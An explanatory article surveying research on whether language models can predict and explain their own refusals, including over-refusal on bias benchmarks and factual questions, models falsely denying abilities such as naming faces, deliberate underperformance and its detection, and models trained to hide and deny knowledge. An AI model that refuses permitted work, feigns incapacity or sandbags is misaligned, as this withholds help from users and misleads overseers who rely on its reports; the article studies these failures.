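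*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests whether models can predict their refusals, which is easier than explaining them because a model could predict correctly without knowing why it refuses. In the case of the Danish mayor, a model might correctly report that it is about to decline. To say whether it is withholding the name or doesn't have it, the model would also need to detect whether the name is stored in its weights, and none of these experiments tested whether models can do that.

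## How well models predict and explain their own refusals

Predicting refusals, explaining them correctly and saying "I don't know" only when the answer is unknown to the model are separate abilities, and researchers have tested them separately. A chatbot might correctly predict that it will decline to name the Danish mayor but give the wrong reason. Or it might give the right reason but reply "I don't know" to many other questions that it could answer. Models do best at predicting their refusals, but this ability reveals the least about why they refuse.

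### Predicting a refusal

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and privacy. They range from safe educational questions (Level 1) to clearly harmful requests (Level 5), and each comes in three wordings. Gondil first asked a model to predict whether it would refuse a request and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then sent it the request itself in a fresh conversation. An automated grader classified each reply as a refusal or an answer, counting partial refusals as refusals.

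| Model | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, requests it usually answered | Accuracy, requests it usually refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 3.29 |

The two middle columns cover requests near the boundary, which a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Accuracy fell sharply on these requests for all four models.

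The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. Accuracy depends both on how well a model tells its future refusals from its future answers and on how readily it predicts a refusal. d′ isolates the first of these:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1, z(16%) ≈ −1 and z(98%) ≈ 2.

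Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer another 100. The first correctly predicts 84 of its refusals and raises 16 false alarms, meaning it predicts refusal for 16 requests that it answers. Its d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. The second predicts refusal much more readily, so it catches 98 of its refusals but raises 50 false alarms. Its d′ is 2 − 0 = 2. The two models discriminate equally well, but the first is 84% accurate and the second is 74% accurate. Llama resembles the second model. It was right about 98.9% of the requests that it consistently refused, but only 68.7% of those that it consistently answered.

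Part of the fall near the boundary is arithmetic. If a model refuses a request in one wording out of three, a predictor that gives the same answer for all three can be right at most two-thirds of the time. Both Claude models beat that limit, so their predictions followed some of the effects of wording. With one reply to each of three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The fact that almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60% therefore doesn't support Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely truly undecided.

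### Could an outsider have predicted as well?

The study didn't test how well other models predict these refusals, so it can't show privileged access. It also gives no baseline score, but the published figures allow an estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and missed 3 refusals. These counts and its d′ imply that it refused about 240 of 900 prompts, so always predicting an answer would have been right about 73% of the time.

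A slightly better rule is to predict refusal only at Levels 4 and 5. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at Level 3 and 57% at Level 4. These rates fit Sonnet 4's total if it answered nearly everything at Levels 1 and 2 and refused nearly everything at Level 5. In that case, the rule would be right about 93% of the time, which is Sonnet 4's own score.

Sonnet 4 did better than this rule at Level 4, where the outcome was in doubt. Its predictions were wrong 20.7% of the time, against 43% for the rule. At Level 3 it did worse than the rule, which would almost never be wrong there. The model wrongly expected to refuse many of these requests and had an error rate of 9.0%. So Sonnet 4 had some information about which of the likely harmful requests it would refuse, but a careful reader might have seen the same differences between them. The model's own rating of a request's harm was the best predictor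 of its mistakes, with a modest correlation of 0.27. This would make sense if the models judged mainly by how harmful a request looked, as an outsider would.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline one part of a request and help with another, and the prediction prompt didn't tell them how to count such replies. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

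Stated confidence was useful for some models and misleading for others. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence, which was lower than its overall accuracy.

### Asking a model to write questions it would refuse

A harder test is to have the model invent a request that it would refuse. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would clearly refuse at least once in four attempts. Each question asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture.

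When Jordan asked Opus 5 to introspect and write such questions, 9 of its 40 were usable (22.5%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol wrote 40 after seeing real examples of questions that Opus 5 had declined and others it had answered, and 28 were usable (70.0%). Jordan concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because the other writer, GPT-5.6 sol, had examples to work from. When it worked from a written description instead, only 10 of its 100 questions were usable. When it had examples but also had to use a different combination of institution and accusation each time, 22.8% were usable, about the same as for Opus 5. Some of the 70% may therefore have come from staying close to the examples. The safer conclusion is that a short list of Opus 5's past behavior was more useful than Opus 5's own view of what it would refuse.

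### The grounds that models state

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used a judge model to sort the refusals by the reason they gave. A refusal was "ethics-based" if the model called the request harmful, illegal or wrong, and "policy-based" if it attributed the limit to its developer's rules. Of the refusals, 70% were ethics-based, 23% gave no reason, 6% were policy-based and 1% cited a lack of ability. The judge model agreed with human annotators on the reason in 72 of 77 test cases.

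These categories describe the wording of refusals, not their causes. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests because they are unethical, "this is harmful" and "my guidelines forbid this" could both fairly describe the same refusal. The stated grounds can also change without any change to the weights. When Li and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of its refusals that gave no ground fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave ethical grounds rose from 75% to 83%. They didn't see this consistently in other models. Since every request was harmful, the 1% figure for incapacity is weak evidence of how often models falsely claim to be unable to do ordinary tasks.

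One way to test the reason a model gives for refusing is to change something the reason doesn't mention and see whether the model still refuses. Jordan's questions about institutions allow this test. Two coding agents read refusals of the 60 questions in the main experiment. For 53 of the questions, both agents classed the stated reason as some version of "I would be guessing". They never agreed that a model had refused because the question was wrong in itself.

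"I would be guessing" doesn't seem to be the whole cause of these refusals, because the earlier conversation changed how often Opus 5 answered even when that conversation provided no useful evidence. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when the question opened the conversation, and 10.8% of the time after a harmless factual question on the same topic, such as what "safety culture" means in aviation. That definition doesn't help anyone pick the worst airline, so Opus 5 would have been guessing about as much with it as without it. The rate was 65.8% after Opus 5 had responded to a more extreme version of the same question, usually by declining at least part of it. Guessing may still be part of the cause, but then the conversation also changed how readily the model guesses, and its explanation leaves this out.

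Another test changes something the stated ground does mention. Jordan also collected refusals of requests from public test sets. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A coding agent read 20 of the refusals and classed them all as objections to the request itself. A language model then rewrote 265 of the requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models had refused every original at least once, but they answered 263 of the rewritten versions on every attempt. Chance variation alone would have produced about 29 such results. Here the refusals depended on what the user would receive, much as an objection to the request implies. However, the rewriting may also have changed the tone, and Jordan didn't run a control that changed only the wording.

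### Grounds that are true but may not be the cause

The reason a model gives for refusing can be true of the question and still leave out what led the model to refuse. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 900 harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. They sorted the refusals into those that cited missing evidence, those that cited safety and those that gave no clear reason.

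In one condition, an instruction before the question told the model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones normally and explain briefly. This shouldn't have increased refusals, but in InternVL3-2B it nearly doubled them.

| InternVL3-2B's response | No instruction | Safety instruction before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted an answer | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Refused, citing missing evidence | 8.6% | 16.0% |
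| Refused, citing safety | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Refused without a clear ground | 5.3% | 9.8% |

Most of the added refusals that gave a reason cited missing evidence. That reason was correct, since the images didn't contain the answers, but the model refused these questions more often because of an instruction about harm. A more charitable reading is that the request for an explanation made the model examine the images more closely and notice what was missing. The effect was also smaller in a larger model of the same family and absent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

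With the same image, question and instruction, moving the instruction from before the question to after it also changed whether the model refused in 14–24% of cases, depending on the model and instruction. In another 5–9% of cases, the model refused both times but on different grounds.

### Knowing when to refuse and naming the reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models identify what is wrong with a question. The researchers began with 100 questions that leading models could answer from a supplied passage, then altered the question or the passage to introduce one of six flaws. For example, asking for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries is a mismatch in the level of detail, and asking about a company's nonexistent Mars division is a false premise. A competent model should still answer the mildest versions, but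 it should refuse the others and select the code for the right flaw.

GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, because it was so cautious that it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It named the right flaw 54.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, refusing with the right code in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. On a harder version with several documents per question, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

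When models chose the wrong code, they tended to choose "missing information". The six flaws were about equally common, so a perfect model would have used this code for about one refusal in six, but it made up a quarter of all predictions. In these tests, when a model said that information was missing, the question often had a different flaw.

Some of these errors are debatable. A passage with two salaries lacks the information needed for a city's average, so "missing information" isn't an absurd description of it. A wrong label can also be a faithful explanation, as when a model mistakes an ambiguous question for one with missing information, refuses for that reason, and says so. RefusalBench scores whether the stated ground fits the question, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which the model attaches a stock label to a refusal with some other cause.

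### Whether "I don't know" tracks ignorance

If a model's "I don't know" is informative, the model should say it most often about the questions it would get wrong. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure this with the Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. The index is the rank correlation, across a set of questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would be wrong if it had to answer. A value of 1 means that ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

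In an invented example, two models have the same chance of answering each of five questions wrongly. The only difference is that Model B learned in training to decline the question about the Danish mayor, which both models would usually get right.

| Question | Chance of error if forced to answer (rank) | Chance that model A refuses (rank) | Chance that model B refuses (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danish mayor | 10% (1) | 5% (1) | 95% (5) |
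| Question 2 | 30% (2) | 40% (3) | 40% (2) |
| Question 3 | 50% (3) | 20% (2) | 20% (1) |
| Question 4 | 80% (4) | 60% (4) | 60% (3) |
| Question 5 | 95% (5) | 90% (5) | 90% (4) |

With *n* questions and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each question, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For model A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the index is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For model B, they add up to 22, so the index is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. In a set this small, one suppressed fact is enough to eliminate the relationship.

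Researchers usually see only one reply per question, not these probabilities. Pan and colleagues therefore test the model twice, letting it decline questions in the first pass and making it answer those questions in the second. They then assume that the tendencies to refuse and to be wrong follow a joint bell curve, and find the correlation that best fits the counts. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 50 wrong. If it then gets 35 of the declined questions wrong when forced to answer, its Refusal Index is 0.57.

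None of the 16 models they tested did that well on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a model declines half the questions and would get half of all the questions wrong, an index of 0.52 means it would get about 68% of the questions it declines wrong, and 32% of those it answers. At 0.12, the figures are 54% and 46%, so you could infer almost nothing from "I don't know" about which questions the model can answer.

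Even the best-scoring models declined many questions they could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in SimpleQA. Under the same bell-curve assumption, its published scores imply that it would have got roughly a fifth of those declined questions right if forced to answer. Some of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses, but guesses are rarely right when the answer is a particular name or date.

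Telling a model to be careful doesn't solve this. Pan and colleagues gave five models four sets of instructions, from mildly to very cautious. On average, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean for refusal rates but only 9% for the index. The models said "I don't know" more often without getting much better at choosing when to say it. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between models.

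Refusals tracked errors less well when models worked from documents that didn't settle the question. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts. The average fell to 0.32 on a mixed set in which half the questions came with documents that lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when those documents contradicted each other.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites AbstentionBench's finding that training models to reason makes them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Switching reasoning on may make less difference, since Qwen3-32B scored 0.34 on SimpleQA with and without it.

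The index is also limited as a test of whether a model is suppressing what it knows, because it treats a fact as unknown if the model gets it wrong when forced to answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they encode, and Pan and colleagues would count a refusal in such a case as well placed. Suppression can produce the same result. If training makes a model give a false name whenever a user presses it about the mayor, its "I don't know" will raise its score even though it knows the name.

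## How models misdescribe what they can do

When a model replies "I can't do that", it makes a claim about its abilities. Such a claim is easier to check than a stated reason, because a tester can get the model to attempt the task and see whether it succeeds. These checks show that models deny abilities they have and also predict successes they don't achieve.

### Faces that models decline to name

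In September 2023, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4 that accepts images to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests of whether this model would identify people in photographs. The researchers used existing sets of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and photographs of employees to represent private individuals. OpenAI reports that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and bring its accuracy at identifying people to 0%.

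That 0% means the model was declining to choose, not that it recognized nobody. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as offering five options, so a model that recognized nobody and guessed would score about 20%. An appendix to the card charts the ability to match a person across photographs and to name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. OpenAI also treats identification as a policy question, asking whether models *should* name public figures such as Alan Turing from their images. It hopes to let blind users identify people some day, as sighted people do.

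The card also helps explain why such refusals reveal so little. For a related kind of request, such as asking for the personality type of someone in a photograph, OpenAI wanted the model to reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Nobody can read a personality type from a photograph, so "can't" is accurate here. OpenAI also graded the style of the refusals and counted only short ones as correct. Post-training raised the share of refusals in the correct style from 7.5% to 50% for these questions, and from 44.4% to 72.2% for requests for illicit advice.

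Later models used nearly the same words about faces they knew. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 responded to a photograph of Barack Obama with "Sorry, I can't help with that", while Claude Sonnet 4 described the room without naming him. When shown Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan in a street, Claude replied that it could not identify them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models named Obama. After the tester changed the instructions to say that the model had permission to name people and must begin its reply with "The people in the image are", GPT-4.1 and Claude correctly named all three.

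The test was fair because the new instructions contained no names, and it showed that training had suppressed an ability the models had. However, it used only a few pictures of very famous people. Newer models may also respond differently, since developers often revise such wording.

A photograph of a little-known man produced the most informative replies. Under the original instructions, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't identify him, much as it had declined to name Obama. Under the new ones it replied "I don't know", which was probably true. With the suppression lifted, its statements of ignorance had become useful evidence of whether it recognized someone. Mistral Small 3.2, which had named Obama, replied to the same photograph that it couldn't identify people in images. It probably didn't recognize the man, and described this gap in its knowledge as a missing ability.

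### "Cannot be determined"

A model can also respond that a question can't be answered when the text it was given contains the answer. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes. In an invented example, a passage mentions that a young man and an old man took a computer course, and the question is which of them struggled. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In a second version, the passage adds that the young man failed the final exercise and the old man finished early, so the right answer is the young man.

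| Model | Accuracy when the passage gives the answer | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% | 97.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.3% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | 99.9% |

Sonnet, Mythos and Opus are separate lines of models, so the first column doesn't show one model getting steadily worse. Only the fall from 81.3% to 72.1% is between one version of a model and the next.

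Opus 4.8 answered "cannot be determined" to roughly 27% of the questions whose answer was in the passage, which accounted for about 97% of its errors on those questions. It chose the wrong person in fewer than 1%. The extra caution brought no measurable benefit, since Opus 4.7 had already scored 99.9% on the unanswerable questions. Anthropic classifies the change as over-refusal, not bias, because the remaining errors hardly lean toward or away from stereotypes.

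The model had the fact in its prompt, so ignorance in the usual sense can't explain these errors. The model may have misread the passage, or it may have learned to prefer the safe option whenever a question links a social group to an unflattering trait. A learned habit seems more likely to me, because the drop from Opus 4.7 was largest on items about disability and nationality.

 

Repeating the test with neutral names in place of the social groups would help settle the matter. If accuracy recovered, the habit would be the cause. Anthropic ran the test with reasoning off and no system prompt, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

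### Overconfidence before and during a task

On coding tasks, by contrast, models tend to overestimate what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most tended to give higher estimates to the problems they went on to solve than to those they failed. More capable models gave better estimates only within the Claude family.

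A second experiment made failure costly. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a solved problem and charging $1 for a failed one. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars

so a model should accept only if *p* is above 0.5. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract offered. A model that puts its chance at 80% when it is really 50% expects to make 60 cents and makes nothing.

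The models could see their earlier results, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and earned more, although it became no better at telling which problems it could solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were inaccurate.

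The overconfidence persisted on longer tasks. Ten models attempted 499 software repairs, using tools up to 70 times on each, and re-estimated their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. In the two earlier experiments, Barkan and colleagues had to switch reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate.

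Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also made slightly more false factual claims. If both figures are shares of all the questions, Opus 5 must have declined to answer fewer of them.

Overconfidence also makes it harder for a model to deliberately underperform to a chosen score. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, believes it can solve 80, and wants to score exactly 50. It tries to solve 50 of the 80 and fails the rest on purpose. Only three-quarters of those attempts succeed, so it scores about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot in this way, probably by enough for testers to notice.

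### Where the errors come from

The errors have more specific sources than a general tendency to understate ability, which can't explain why a model denies recognizing Obama, or to overstate it, which can't explain why one refuses to read an answer off the page.

Trained scripts are the most direct cause of models misdescribing their abilities, since a model learns its stock refusals whether or not they are true. If a later version gains an ability that a script denies, the same training examples will still teach it to deny having that ability.

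Pretraining text mostly predates the model that learns from it, so what it teaches the model about language models mainly describes older ones and can mislead the model about its own abilities. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, when most writing about language models described programs that handled only text. A model that relied on that writing would deny that it could see pictures. Post-training can correct this, but only for abilities the developer thinks to cover. Developers' own documents can also be out of date. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed outdated guidance for models without reasoning from its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It had released its first reasoning model almost two years earlier.

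A system prompt, the text a company places ahead of the conversation, is often a model's only source of information about the product it is running in. If the prompt lists an image generator, the model can correctly report that it makes pictures, but its report will be out of date if the prompt is. A few sentences giving GPT-4.1 permission to name faces changed it from refusing to answering, with the same weights.

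Tools cause similar errors because a company can add or remove them without retraining the model. A model that learned to say it can't browse the web may keep saying so after the company connects a search engine. Another may promise to look something up in a product that has no search. Filters are even harder for a model to report on. OpenAI ran images sent to GPT-4V through a separate program that read any text in them and scored it for harmful content. The model's weights would not record what that program decided about a particular image.

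The last source is the character that post-training teaches the model to play. Fiction, journalism and chat transcripts contain many AI assistants with familiar limits, and a model may state a limit because such an assistant would. Playing a character can also lead a model to claim abilities it lacks, as when Gemini claimed to have read its poem aloud. A limit stated in character can still be true. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 often says it cannot introspect reliably. This fits most of the experimental evidence, but a model could learn to say it without detecting anything about itself.

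It is unclear how often each source causes a wrong description. One useful check is to change only what the model can do, for example by disconnecting a search tool without editing the prompt. The model's report should then change if it tries the tool before answering, but not if it is repeating a stock answer.

### A single case of "learned incapacity"

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, proposes the term "learned incapacity" for denials that come from training. It adapts the psychological term "learned helplessness", which describes people or animals that, after repeated harm they couldn't control, stop trying to escape even when they can. Lee's evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean with a commercial model that the paper doesn't name.

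Early in the conversation, the model analyzed the Korean market for AI hiring software in detail and judged that a platform replacing the whole hiring process had almost no chance. When Lee asked the model to critically assess its own developer, it replied that it had no access to internal documents, though it hadn't needed such documents to assess other companies. When Lee pointed this out, the model agreed that an outside observer would find this obviously inconsistent.

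The contrast is suggestive, but the study can't show how common it is, because Lee selected material in which the model refused only on sensitive topics. The refusals could also reflect the length of the conversation or pressure from Lee, rather than the topic. Ordinary answers dominated roughly the first 30 turns, and questions about the developer accumulated later, as Lee pressed the model about its contradictions.

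The study also doesn't show that the model could have done what it declined to do. A model that analyzes one company well may not have the facts to analyze another. The model did discuss its developer more freely once Lee called it "company X", but by then Lee had given the model the theory and its conclusion over dozens of turns, so the exchange wasn't a fair test of what the model knew.

The model's admissions are even weaker evidence. Late in the session, under a hypothetical framing, it described itself as a tool for "gaslighting all of humanity". Lee treats this as a role the model constructed, not as proof of the developer's intentions. The model may have been doing little more than going along with a persistent user.

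Lee also fits a mathematical model in which the tendency to refuse depends on the gap between "alignment pressure" *A* and "competence" *C*:

tendency to refuse = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

Here β sets how sharply refusals respond to the gap. Lee infers the gap from the same replies the gap is meant to describe, so the equation restates the pattern without explaining it. Lee also chose a smoothing setting so that the average probability of self-descriptive replies, in turns labeled self-descriptive, came out near 0.5. The paper then interprets values near 0.5 as a sign that such replies occur in a transitional state, which is circular.

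Lee presents the work as exploratory, makes no causal claim, and considers keyword filters, missing information and legal caution as other explanations. In a stronger study, a researcher would ask the model the same question about its developer and a competitor in many fresh conversations, and supply equivalent facts about both. If the model still declined to answer only when asked about its developer, missing information could not be the reason.

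### What developers ask of a model that declines

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be open about declining a request but doesn't always have to give its reasons. Under the constitution, deliberately giving a weaker answer and presenting it as a full effort is a form of dishonesty. Claude may therefore withhold its reasons for declining, as long as it doesn't pretend to be unable.

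OpenAI's rules also discourage pretending. The company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026, then reorganized the document in October around five values, including honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they know and don't know. A model that claims not to know something it knows would break that rule. But the rule doesn't by itself forbid withholding a reason, because a model can be open about having information without explaining why it won't share it.

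A company may find it awkward for its model to state some of its reasons for refusing. The Model Spec of October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) lists three aims: serving users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. If a refusal served mainly to protect the company, a user would find that hard to recognize from "I can't help with that".

Models also don't always follow written rules. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of its rules. In tests against an earlier version, OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't measure how often the models were honest about refusing.

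The rules leave room for doubt about some refusals to name people from their faces. "Sorry, I can't help with that" withholds a reason, but it is true if "can't" means "am not allowed to". Claude Sonnet 4 came much closer to pretending when it said it could not identify two people it was able to name. "I don't name people from photographs" would be just as short and would keep the reason private without denying the ability.

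## Telling suppression from ignorance by questioning the model

A rule against pretending not to know something is hard to enforce by questioning a model, because "I don't have that information" reads the same whether it is true or false. The tester needs questions that a model hiding the Danish mayor's name would answer differently from one that never learned it. Researchers have designed several such tests.

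| Test | If training suppressed the fact | If the model lacks the fact | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | The right answer slips out more often than guessing would produce it | The right answer appears only as often as guessing allows | Lucky guesses, or suppression so strong that nothing slips out |
| Offer the answer among decoys | The score is far above chance, or far below it | The score is near chance | A habit of picking one position, or badly chosen decoys |
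| Set a task that needs the fact without asking for it | The model does the task correctly and still denies knowing the fact | The model does no better than chance | Clues in the task itself |
| Ask equally obscure questions on permitted topics | The model answers these and declines the sensitive ones | The model fails on both about equally often | Questions that are less equal in obscurity than they look |
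| Ask the base model or an earlier version | The earlier model answers and the current one doesn't | Usually neither answers | Later training that erased the fact instead of hiding it |

### Recognizing an answer among decoys

Multiple-choice questions give the clearest arithmetic, because the tester knows how an ignorant model should score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. If it knows none of the answers and guesses each time, the number it gets right has

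mean = 100 × 0.25 = 25

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 60 is eight standard deviations above the mean, so the model must know many of the answers. A score of 8 also shows knowledge, because a model has to recognize the right answers to avoid them so often. That score is nearly four standard deviations below the mean, and a guessing model would score that low only about once in 80,000 tests.

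The low score requires more knowledge than the high one. If a model recognizes *k* answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (100 − k)/4 when it tries to do well. If it avoids every answer it recognizes, it scores (100 − k)/4. A score of 60 therefore implies that it recognizes about 47 answers, and a score of 8 implies 68.

Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested it on three small models with ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. When told to underperform deliberately, none of the models scored below chance in any of four subjects. Two mostly kept giving their usual answers. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but by choosing option E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

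The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, could avoid right answers when given the more specific instruction to pick the least likely option. In economics, Qwen scored 2.4% and Phi scored 3.0%. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence of knowledge, but a model that is hiding knowledge may never score that low. Cacioli notes that such scores are rare even among people who fake an impairment. Larger models might avoid right answers when given only a general instruction to underperform, which these small models did not do.

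A habit like Llama's could also make a low score misleading. If option C is right for only 8 of 100 questions, an ignorant model that always picks C will score 8. Testers can prevent this by moving the options around. Calderon and colleagues shuffled them so that the right answer appeared in each of the four positions twice in eight attempts. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, set a stricter standard, counting a model as knowing an answer only if it picked that answer in every rotation of the options. With four options, a random guesser passes on average one question in 4⁴ = 256, and a model that always picks C never passes.

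Dingeto argues that behavior alone can't distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that never had it, because both can give the same wrong output. This is true of a single reply, but a score of 60 or 8 out of 100 can distinguish them. A change in which answer positions a model favors is weaker evidence. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats such a change as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance, but a model can stop trying on questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

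The choice of decoys also affects the result, because an ignorant model can rule out implausible ones, and a model that knows the truth may choose ones that match what it was trained to say. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) gives two examples about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, with decoys written to match a censored account. A model with 8 billion weights strongly preferred the true statement that the government sent soldiers against civilian protesters. It failed just as clearly on a more provocative item, where the true statement was that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. A tester who used only the second item might have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject. But the two items test different facts, so the provocative wording may not fully explain the difference.

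### Repeated sampling

Asking again is useless if the reply never changes. But most chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so even an unlikely answer should appear eventually. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing the right answer, the probability of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The method can also mislead for the same reason. Suppose a model doesn't know the mayor's name and picks at random from 50 common Danish surnames, one of which is right. Then *p* is 0.02, and the model has a 92% chance of naming the mayor at least once in 128 attempts.

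Giving the same test to a model that certainly lacks the fact solves this problem. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this with TOFU, a benchmark built on biographies of invented authors. It compared a control model that had never trained on the biographies it was asked about with models that had, two of which had then gone through the unlearning methods NPO and BLUR-NPO.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 128 attempts |
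|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biographies | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Control, never trained on them | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to make models forget. The control, a model that had never seen the facts, weakens that conclusion for these two methods on this benchmark. The unlearned model beat the control by only 12 percentage points after NPO and did worse than the control after BLUR-NPO. Lucky guesses could account for most of the apparent leaks. Another of their examples shows how easy some guesses are. When asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, a control model that had not trained on the news story gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

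A pattern across many replies is better evidence than a single correct reply. Suppose the mayor had a rare surname, and it appears in nine of 100 replies while no other name appears more than twice. A model guessing from common Danish surnames would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

A model that fails to give the right answer 1,000 times may still know it. *Inside-Out* sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse was or which company made a product. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer, although a measure based on its internal activations ranked that answer above all the wrong ones. This happened without anyone training the models to hide such facts, so deliberate suppression could presumably keep an answer out of the samples too.

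### Tasks that need the fact without asking for it

A model trained to deny knowing a fact may still use it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to make denials that the researchers knew were false. They fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 2 9B model on 500 examples in which its advice always suited a user of one gender. The training data never stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. They used further examples to train the model to deny knowing the gender.

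When a user asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", one of these models replied that it had no information about this. The researchers then gave it two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, with no clue to the gender in the wording. The model did about as well as the original Gemma did when its prompt stated the gender, whereas the original scored at or near chance without that information. The trained model was therefore using information it had said it didn't have.

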